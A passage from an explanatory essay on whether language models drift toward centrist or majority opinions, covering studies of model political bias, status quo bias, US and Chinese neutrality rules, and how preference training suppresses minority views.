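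The theorem also requires positions to lie on a single scale. Suppose three equally large groups are dividing a fixed budget among themselves. Under any proposed division, two groups could gain by taking money from the third, so no proposal wins against every alternative. Politics with several separate issues usually has the same problem. Models' political choices don't fit neatly on one scale either. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany, found a bias that doesn't fit a simple left-right divide. It attributes the bias to public discussion, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and routine healthcare spending.

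Preference training, a part of post-training, is closer to an election. People compare two answers at a time, and a reward model learns which answers tend to win. If the 100 taxpayers acted as raters and each picked the answer nearer to their own view, the 30 percent answer would beat each of the other two and get the highest score. So the same people could produce a pretrained model that most often proposes 50 percent and an assistant that proposes 30. Real raters also care about clarity and politeness, but if any stage of training pulls a model towards a median view, it is probably this one. That median would be the raters', and raters can be a poor sample of the public, as OpenAI's mostly young and college-educated raters were.

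Competition between AI companies might also push their products towards the middle, though less strongly than an election pushes two parties. Dissatisfied users can choose among half a dozen chatbots, while a voter who dislikes both parties has few other options. A chatbot can also agree with each user in turn, which is harder for a party because it has to present much the same programme to everyone.

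### Is the middle more likely to be right?

The median voter theorem is about which position wins, and a winning position can be wrong. Believing a claim just because it is the midpoint of two others is a fallacy, though some people trust moderate answers because they expect the truth to lie between the extremes. If a historian finds that soldiers killed 10,000 people in a massacre and a denier claims that they killed nobody, the midpoint is 5,000. Neither has evidence for that figure, and accepting it would concede half the deaths to the denier. People can also move a midpoint by exaggerating. A union that expects an arbitrator to split the difference has reason to ask for a 20 percent raise when it wants 10.

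A thoughtful centrist can reply that moderation is a policy for people who don't know the truth, and that it makes no claim about where the truth lies. Suppose the best tax rate is either 20 or 50 percent, with equal probability, and the harm from choosing a wrong rate grows with the square of the error. Choosing 20 percent has an expected harm of

½ × 0² + ½ × 30² = 450,

and so does choosing 50 percent. Choosing 35 percent has an expected harm of 15², or 225, even though 35 percent is certainly not the best rate.

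This is a good argument for hedging, but it supports choosing the midpoint only if the two possibilities are equally likely. If 20 percent is right with probability 0.9, the best choice is 23 percent. The argument also depends on large errors doing disproportionate harm and on a compromise being workable. There is no workable compromise, for example, between having a country drive on the left and having it drive on the right.

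A model has less need to compromise than a government, which must set one tax rate. A model can tell the user that the evidence points to either 20 or 50 percent and explain what would settle the question. The centrist's argument therefore applies mainly when a user wants a single recommendation, and it doesn't justify reporting a compromise figure for the deaths in a massacre.

### Moderate on every issue or only on average

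Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, borrow a distinction from political science between three kinds of moderate voter: those with no opinions, those with moderate opinions on most issues, and those with strong opinions that cancel out on average. Most American voters have this last kind of mixture.

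A model's overall score on a left-right scale doesn't show how moderate or radical it is on a single issue. Suppose one model recommends a compromise on both guns and healthcare, while another recommends abolishing gun laws and nationalising the hospitals. Both might score zero, but a user who asks only about guns gets a moderate answer from the first and a radical one from the second.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested 31 language models to see which description fits them. The models are all old by now, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the most capable. The researchers told the models to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a Supreme Court judge or an ordinary voter. The models then voted on 495 bills from the 2023–2024 Congress, decided 59 Supreme Court cases and answered 46 questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans. Because people had already voted on these bills, decided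 these cases and answered these questions, the researchers could place people and models on the same scales.

Whether these models were centrist depended heavily on whom the researchers compared them with. The models fell between the two parties' legislators on the main partisan scale. On a second scale, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86 percent of the Democrats in Congress. Compared with the judges, most models fell between the liberal and conservative blocs. Compared with the voters, they resembled Democrats, and even the most conservative model was more liberal than the average woman.

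Some of the models' apparent moderation as judges may have been error. Many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous, and the models often disagreed with both blocs in those cases. A model that answered at random would also fall between the blocs.

The models often took strong positions on individual issues. The French model Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and police. GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan, taking liberal positions on nearly every issue. The issue scores mattered for a further experiment on persuasion, since a model that is liberal on average might still push its users to the right on policing.

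The evidence for cancelling is weaker than it first appears. One of the paper's measures of inconsistency codes each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then takes the variance. If a respondent's answers average *m*, the variance is

1 − *m*²,

because every answer squared is 1. A respondent who splits evenly gets the maximum of 1, even if she is only mildly for some modest proposals and mildly against others. Since "support" and "oppose" leave no room for a moderate opinion, this measure can't separate people with moderate views from people whose strong views cancel out.

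The scores for separate issues are better evidence, though they can also overstate how extreme a model is. Strong Democrats disagree with one another somewhat, which pulls their average towards the middle. A model that always gives the party's usual answer will therefore look more extreme than the average strong Democrat, even though each of its answers is common among strong Democrats.

### Six models and the Swedish parties

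In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a political questionnaire, so the researchers asked for letters to the editor, policy briefs, speeches and other texts. They combined 77 such tasks with 107 propositions, most of them from voting-advice websites, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively. The six models wrote 148,302 texts in Swedish.

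Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text on a scale from −2 (only arguments against the proposition) to 2 (only arguments for it). The researchers averaged the ratings for the neutral requests and compared them with the parties' positions on 97 of the propositions. The table lists the parties from left to right and gives the average distance between each party and each model, where zero would mean identical positions.

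| Party | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
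| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and Sweden's largest. Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates, and GPT was almost as close to the Centre Party. But none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In a statement from Chalmers University of Technology, Bruinsma concludes that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

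They may do so partly because of how the scale works. A party's position is always 2, 1, −1 or −2, so a model that wrote perfectly neutral text on everything would be between 1 and 2 points away from every party. All the distances in the table are in that range. The neutral model would be nearest to whichever party most often gave a mild answer, whether that party was on the left, on the right or in the centre.

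The models also tended to support whatever the request mentioned. No model argued mainly against any of the 107 propositions, which included leaving the European Union and leaving NATO, in half or more of its texts. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. People who want one of these rarely want the other. A model that writes supportively about both will look centrist on average, but its support mostly comes from carrying out the writing task.

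GPT got near the middle in a different way, by writing mostly neutral or balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok and DeepSeek wrote purely supportive texts much more often. These comparisons depend on Gemini's ratings, and two human coders had not finished checking a sample of 540 texts when the paper appeared.

Grok's positions correlated least with those of the other models. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, its answers averaged 1.22 and the others' averaged −0.03. Its answers were also more favourable to deporting dual citizens and to life sentences for teenagers. But a model can differ from other models and still be closer to a country's political centre. Grok's answers were mildly against a third legal gender, at −0.46. The Social Democrats, Moderates, Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats, which together held about three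 quarters of the seats in parliament, all strongly opposed it, so on this question Grok was nearer to the middle of Swedish politics than the other models were.

### A preference for existing policy

A third body of evidence suggests that models favour whatever is already in place. In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović published *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), models advised going ahead with a plan 70 percent of the time when it was already in place, but 34 percent when it was new.

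In one scenario from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already the policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the loss from 1 to 100 percent, and presented each version both as a new plan and as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers, and differences between the chatbots accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation.

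According to ScholarPeer, presenting a plan as existing policy multiplied the odds of a favourable answer by 7.5 on average. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (70 to 30 against 34 to 66). The published figure is presumably higher because it compares answers that the same chatbot gave to the same scenario.

Someone who wanted the middle position on bird protection would give the same advice whether or not the pause was in force. A model with this bias would defend a wealth tax in a country that has one and advise against it in a country that doesn't. This is conservatism in the literal sense, and it can protect left-wing policies as easily as right-wing ones. Some of it is reasonable, since an existing policy has survived some scrutiny and repealing it has drawbacks. But the scenarios held the main trade-off fixed, and these drawbacks seem unlikely to justify such a large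 difference every time.

The wording of the questions could also explain part of the effect. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier experiment in which models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, and also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model would tend to answer "no" both when asked whether to adopt a policy and when asked whether to repeal it.

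The models showed no strong bias against change in advice on recipes or home heating. Their advice on cars was biased against change and also lagged behind current behaviour. They recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, in line with local habits, but in both countries they did so less often than people were already buying them.

### Why the tests disagree

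Chatbots looked much less centrist in The Washington Post's mid-2026 test than in the Swedish results. The newspaper asked them about controversial political issues and checked whether they presented both sides. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Even Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, did so half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of cases. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, yet a version of GPT wrote the most balanced texts in Sweden.

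Bruinsma and colleagues and the Post both tested Grok 4.3, so a difference in model version can't explain its two results. In both tests it was conservative on transgender issues. The Post found that Grok often gave only left-leaning arguments, while Bruinsma and colleagues placed it to the right of the other models in Sweden. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first measure counts one-sided answers and the second compares models with each other. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a third test, by the company Forum AI, in which Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. That test covered elections and geopolitics, and the choice of topics could easily reverse Grok's result.

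The scoring method affects the result as much as the choice of topics does. Suppose one model gives balanced answers to ten questions, and another gives five left-wing and five right-wing answers. Averaging the scores would give both models a zero. The Post's method would count ten balanced answers for the first model and none for the second.

The result also depends on the task. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), models argued faithfully for either side when users asked them to. When users wanted help with a real decision, the models followed the users' stated preferences less closely and were just as opinionated as before. The Swedish models also complied with most requests to argue for or against a proposition. Writing tasks may therefore hide opinions that appear when a person asks for advice. A test in which a model pretends to be a voter may partly measure the model's predictions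 of what American voters think.

All these tests also use single requests. In the Chalmers statement, Bruinsma points out that a regular user's history with a chatbot can become part of the context for its next answer. A model that gives balanced answers in every published test could therefore still give one-sided answers to a committed socialist who has talked with it for a month.

### Who defines the centre?

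Researchers can choose a comparison group and explain their choice. Governments that regulate or buy AI have more power to decide what counts as neutral, and the American and Chinese governments have both written rules about it.

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

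All the order's examples of ideology, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, come from the left. The general principle would also cover right-wing dogma, but a company that used the examples to work out what its customer objects to would learn only about the left. Some of the examples are also partly factual. Evidence can help show whether a lending system disadvantages Black applicants, so treating systemic racism as dogma from the outset could conflict with the principle of truth-seeking.

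The guidance for agencies focuses less on ideology and more on documents. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, resources for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also request the system prompt, the results of bias tests and details of any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. The guidance does not set a maximum level of bias or identify the political centre. It covers purchases by federal agencies, exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

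China's rules apply much more widely, to any service that generates content for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), require these services to uphold "core socialist values". The services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image. Developers must also take steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. On most subjects a developer can follow both the content rules and the data rules, but they conflict when an accurate document damages the country's image.

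A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these aims into procedures. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) requires a developer to check a random sample from each source before collecting data from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. The developer must then filter the data it collects. If the authorities put view C in that category, the running example would just pass, with 5 C documents in 100, and the developer would have to filter out those five. If one of the A documents were a C document instead, the developer could not use the source and would lose the other 94 documents too.

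The standard also tells developers to make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is an unusually direct official demand for mainstream answers, but it covers both scientific knowledge and common perception without ranking them. The two conflict on many questions about food and medicine. On political subjects, common perception in China partly reflects newspapers that the state scripts.

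A related draft standard on training data is more explicit about politics. Its definition of safety includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule, according to the translators' note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply such standards. The translators of the final standard on AI services doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete hard and release new models quickly.

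The American and Chinese governments both ask for accuracy and objectivity, and each uses its own view of politics to decide what falls short. An American company that rejects the order loses federal customers but can still sell its model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that rejects the interim measures can't lawfully offer its model to the public in mainland China.

State pressure could also affect models made elsewhere. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which leading chatbots criticised democratic leaders far more readily than authoritarian ones. The chatbots may be cautious about authoritarian governments, or they may have learned from more criticism of leaders journalists can safely criticise. In either case, a model could seem neutral because it repeats what censors allow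 the press to print.

### How the centre moves

The US government's idea of unbiased AI reversed within a few years. According to Brookings, the Biden administration stressed protection against unlawful discrimination, especially in the government's own use of AI, and Trump then attacked this focus on equity as a toxic ideology. If a developer had adjusted a model to satisfy the first administration, the second could have considered that adjustment a bias.

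The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the American and Swedish results differ partly because Sweden is generally further to the left on matters such as taxes and welfare. Support for publicly funded healthcare, for example, is a partisan position in the United States but an ordinary one in Sweden. The same answers can therefore make a model left-leaning in one country and centrist in another, although models may also answer differently in Swedish than in English.

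The centre of public opinion can move almost the full length of the scale over decades. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriages between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94 percent did. A model that gave the typical American answer of 1958 would now be at an extreme. Because a training corpus contains text from many years, its most frequent view can lag well behind the public's.

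Sometimes the political centre shifts faster than developers can train a model. Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries, and in early March 2022 its Social Democratic prime minister still argued against applying to join NATO. Her government applied in May. A model that learned the mainstream Swedish position from text collected that winter would have been out of date before most developers could finish testing it.

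## Whether minority views disappear from a model's answers

View C, a minority view in the running example, appears in 5 out of 100 documents, so a pretrained model should give it in about 5 out of 100 answers. Preference training can then make the finished assistant give it far less often.

### How a view falls below its share

Preference training pushes a model towards answers that score well with a reward model. Pursuing the score alone would teach the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training maximises

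average reward − *β* × average of ln(*P*<sub>new</sub>/*P*<sub>old</sub>),

where both averages run over the new model's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard solution:

*P*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>old</sub>(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is a possible answer. *P*<sub>old</sub> is the answer's probability before preference training, and *P*<sub>new</sub> is its probability afterwards. *r* is the reward model's score for the answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty, so the reward dominates when *β* is small. *Z*, the sum of *P*<sub>old</sub> × exp(*r*/*β*) over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(*r*/*β*).

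To use the formula, we need the rewards. Reward models usually rest on the assumption that when people choose among all the possible answers, the share who pick an answer is proportional to exp(*r*). Suppose the raters split between A, B and C just as the documents do, and write *p* for a view's share. Its reward is then ln *p* plus a constant, so exp(*r*/*β*) is proportional to *p*<sup>1/*β*</sup>. The old probability is also *p*, so the new one is proportional to

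*p* × *p*<sup>1/*β*</sup> = *p*<sup>1 + 1/*β*</sup>.

At *β* = 1, each share is squared and then divided by the sum of the squares. The table gives the results for several values of *β*.

| Model | A | B | C | Chance that C appears at least once in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 99% |
| *β* = 1 | 88% | 11% | 0.45% | 36% |
| *β* = 0.5 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.035% | 3% |
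| *β* = 0.1 | 99.999% | 0.001% | about 1 in 4 trillion | practically zero |

The majority counts twice in this calculation because it wrote most of the text and makes up most of the raters. Asking the model repeatedly is a poor way to find the missing view, C. For a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a user would need 45 answers from the pretrained model, about 510 at *β* = 1 and about 6,600 at *β* = 0.5.

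*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, 80 percent of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely at first. At *β* = 0.1, the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999 percent of the time. Even a lead of 51 to 49 grows to about 60 to 40 at *β* = 0.1, and to 98 to 2 at *β* = 0.01. This is consistent with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that an old OpenAI model put more than 99 percent of the probability on a single answer.

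Preference training can therefore matter much more than the data mixture. Counting every A document twice lowers C's share from 5 percent to 3. Preference training at *β* = 1 lowers it from 5 percent to 0.45, and doing both lowers it to 0.24. The odds of A against C start at 14 to 1. Counting every A document twice doubles those odds, whereas preference training raises them to 14<sup>1 + 1/*β*</sup> to 1.

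### When the calculation fails

In practice, training may stop before it reaches the optimum that the formula describes. Stopping early preserves more of the original variety, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it can't remove the bias, because training is still moving toward a skewed optimum. The raters may also have different preferences from the writers. If they like all three answers equally, the rewards are equal and the shares stay at 70, 25 and 5.

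The reward model's assumption about choices can also be wrong. It implies that C beats A in 5 comparisons out of 75, or 6.7 percent, regardless of which of the two the holders of B prefer. If they all prefer A, C wins only 5 percent of the time and its share shrinks further.

The most important assumption is that each answer gives only one view. Suppose instead that 1 percent of the pretrained model's answers cover all three views, and that raters pick this combined answer 90 percent of the time and split their other choices 70, 25 and 5 among the single views. At *β* = 0.5, the combined answer rises from 1 percent of the model's answers to about 70 percent. So if raters reward answers that include C, training can bring C into most conversations even while removing it as a separate answer.

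### One popular answer and a thin tail

Researchers have found that real models repeat themselves a lot, though they disagree about how much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured their similarity. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

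Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same one word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to different requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone, even when their ideas differ. Using answers that the original researchers shared, they found that same-request pairs with different ideas have a median similarity of about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

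The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5 percent of 750 answers, along with many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The formula predicts roughly this pattern, in which one answer is far more common than the rest but the others still appear in small numbers.

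Many of the rare comparisons appeared only because some models listed several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never occurred in an answer that gave just one. The models could evidently produce these ideas, but seldom did so when they gave a single metaphor.

Nobody knows whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing so may be copying human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but dropped them because they suspected most had come from language models.

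Reward models may add to the repetition. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people considered about equally good. Since preference training magnifies small differences in reward, a reward model that arbitrarily scores one of several good answers higher can cause that answer to crowd out the rest.

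### Opinions about books

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared the opinions in models' book reviews with those in reviews that people posted on Goodreads before the end of 2017, too early for language models to have written them. For each of 100 books, they used 1,000 human reviews to find the points that reviewers make, such as a complaint about the ending. They then sorted the reviews into five perspectives by the combination of points each one made, and checked how many of the points and perspectives appeared in 100 reviews by each model.

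They tried a plain request and also a version that gave the model a different persona for each review.

| Model | Points covered, plain request | Points covered, personas | Perspectives covered, plain request | Perspectives covered, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 (small version) | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
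| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 69.1% | 38.4% | 44.4% |

Human reviews the researchers had set aside covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives. Given a plain request, the models typically covered one or two of the five. When the Gemini model used personas, it mentioned nearly every point but kept combining them in the same few ways. For example, a set of its reviews might include praise for the prose and complaints about the ending, but no single review with both.

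The models' ratings also varied less than readers' ratings. Readers' star ratings had a standard deviation of 1.30, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1 mini, whose average rating was half a star higher. All these models are small or fairly old, and five perspectives per book is a coarse division, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

### National values and online text

Models can also misrepresent the opinions of whole countries. In an early comparison with international surveys, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that models' answers most resembled opinions in the United States and in some European and South American countries, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024).

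Kazemi and colleagues examined whether a shortage of online text in a language could explain models' errors about its speakers' values. They asked GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o 94 questions from the World Values Survey in 21 languages, and told the models to answer as a citizen of the relevant country. An answer counted as an error if it was at least 50 percent above or below the survey average. The logarithm of the number of websites in a language accounted for 72 percent of the variation in error rates between languages for GPT-4-turbo and 44 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least online text as for those with the most.

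The measure of error is crude. If a country's average on a ten-point scale is 2, an answer of 3 counts as an error, but if the average is 8, an answer of 5 doesn't. Averages also hide disagreement within a country, so a model could get a perfect score while reproducing only one Kenyan opinion on each question. The correlation also doesn't prove that more text would fix the problem, because countries whose languages have few websites differ from the others in many ways. But the weaker relationship for GPT-4o suggests that a developer can partly make up for scarce web text.

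Asking in another language may not bring out other perspectives either. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked models in ten languages to name the most prominent people in various fields. A small number of people dominated the answers across languages.

### Missing from the text or only from the default answer

A view may be missing from a model's answers because the model never learned it or because later training made it unlikely. Preference training can't fix the first problem, because its formula multiplies each answer's original probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that some methods infer the reward from the model's own probabilities, which leaves the reward undefined when the original probability is zero and unreliable when it is very small. Real models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, but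 the probability of an accurate account of an unfamiliar view can be close enough to zero to have much the same effect.

Combining several models doesn't necessarily recover a missing view. Wu and Bodhwani point out that reweighting the models can shift probability among the views already present, but can't add a view that all of them lack. Similarly, raters can't prefer an answer they never see.

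Suppression is easier to reverse because the formula applies to each prompt separately. A model could give view C in 0.035 percent of its answers to "Should the city close the centre to cars?" and still argue for it nearly every time a user writes "Make the case for a complete closure". Raters who reject C may still reward a good argument for it when the user asks for one.

Asking the model about C directly is therefore a way to bring out the missing view and also to test whether the model has learned it. The model has learned the view if its answer includes arguments that C's supporters would recognise as their own. If the answer contains only what critics say about them, the training text probably had too little of the supporters' own writing.

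There is evidence of both problems. In Kazemi and colleagues' study, the errors remained when the prompt named the country, as we would expect if the training data lacked text from some societies. The book reviews look more like suppression, at least in part. Majer and colleagues estimate that DCLM, a web dataset used to train the OLMo 2 models, contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, so these models had seen how varied readers' opinions are.

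But DCLM had only 612 full review pages for the 77 tested books it covered, about eight per book. Summary pages added more reviews, though these were often shortened. An unusual opinion about a particular novel may have been missing from the models' training data, even though the data included plenty of unusual opinions about other novels.

### Prompting for other perspectives

Users can't ask for a view they have never heard of. Jiang and colleagues separately argue that if variety depends only on methods applied while a model writes its answers, users have to choose and configure those methods. They therefore want developers to also preserve variety during training, so that users get it by default. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can ask for variety in its system prompt, which is much cheaper than retraining and requires nothing from the user.

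They tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on 12 topics and 15 models. One described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that a labelling model could classify, and one measure of the spread of the embeddings more than tripled. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

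Personas added more perspectives for some of the models that reviewed books, but slightly reduced the number for OLMo 2 1B. Developers therefore have to test a prompt on each model. Even a prompt that adds new points may leave the overall judgements much the same.

Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a view depended on a single token, such as "yes" or "no", this could exactly undo the effect of preference training. At *β* = 0.5, a temperature of 3 would turn 95.6, 4.4 and 0.035 percent back into 70, 25 and 5 percent. But an essay contains hundreds of other tokens, and a higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common for all of them. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model at a temperature of 1.4 wrote a story about a doctor and her sibling that started sensibly and ended in fragments of computer code.

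### Scoring answers for the views they include

To find out whether a remedy works, researchers need to measure which views an answer includes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced the OvertonScore to measure Overton pluralism. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes the score as the proportion of perspectives within the Overton window that a response includes, and reports that 1,208 people took part in the original study.

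*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated version of the benchmark with 60 questions. For each question, the benchmark groups people by the opinions they wrote in their own words. A judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a response would represent each person. The benchmark averages these predictions within each group before computing the overall score.

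Because the score counts perspectives, omitting view C can lower the score as much as omitting view A, even if only 5 percent of people hold C.

Higher coverage has drawbacks, though. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticizes the OvertonScore for always rising when a response adds a perspective, even though the addition may lose another group's approval and make the response harder to read. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that the score has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A response that seems centrist can therefore leave out views that people hold, and developers who train only for apparent neutrality might reduce coverage without noticing.

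Other benchmarks take their reference views from different sources. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from natural discussions among many people and then uses a model to judge which of those opinions a response expresses. The paper's own method compares models' writing with individual human responses, so it can detect missing events or relationships without predefined categories.

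These methods depend on judges that can tell opinions apart, and models don't always do this well. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 arguments on 100 controversial topics from the debating site Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one five ways in the style of Reddit comments. They then mixed the rewritten arguments into passages and asked 12 models, all now old, how many distinct opinions each passage contained. The most accurate model was right 36 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people, so part of the difficulty is that opinions don't have clear boundaries.

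On the passages that every model got wrong, about 72 percent of the answers were too high, apparently because the models mistook new wording for new opinions. A judge with this weakness would overstate the variety of opinions in a repetitive model's answers. The models also had trouble with passages that concede a point and then argue the opposite, which made up 20 of the 34 passages whose overall side every model misjudged. An answer that briefly acknowledges view C before rejecting it could therefore get credit for representing C.

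### Training methods that keep more of the range

Slocum and colleagues trace much of the lost variety to the penalty in preference training, which does two jobs. It keeps the model's answers plausible by the original model's standards, and it keeps them varied, but *β* controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the second job its own setting, *α*. The result is

*P*<sub>new</sub> ∝ *P*<sub>old</sub><sup>*β*/*α*</sup> × *p*<sup>1/*α*</sup>.

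Setting *α* equal to *β* gives ordinary preference training. In the running example, with *β* at 0.1 and *α* at 1, the shares become about 73, 23 and 4 percent, so C's share stays close to its original value.

In practice, however, the researchers got the best results between these extremes, because quality fell as variety increased. One of their examples sets *α* to twice *β*. With *β* at 0.1, view C would still appear in only about 1 answer in 2 million. A setting that produces more varied stories may therefore leave a view that 5 percent of people hold almost absent from a model's answers.

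In tests on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the standard model kept giving a fictional doctor the same name. The new method produced more variety and damaged the text less than raising the temperature did. On hard school mathematics problems, a model with more variety did 10 percent better than the standard one when given 128 attempts at each problem, but worse when given only one.

One drawback of preserving minority preferences is that it also preserves some mistakes, because disagreement between raters isn't always a difference of opinion. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of this may have been random error. Favouring the majority cancels out such errors, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. A developer could reduce the problem by using a method that preserves minority preferences for disputed questions and ordinary training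 for arithmetic.

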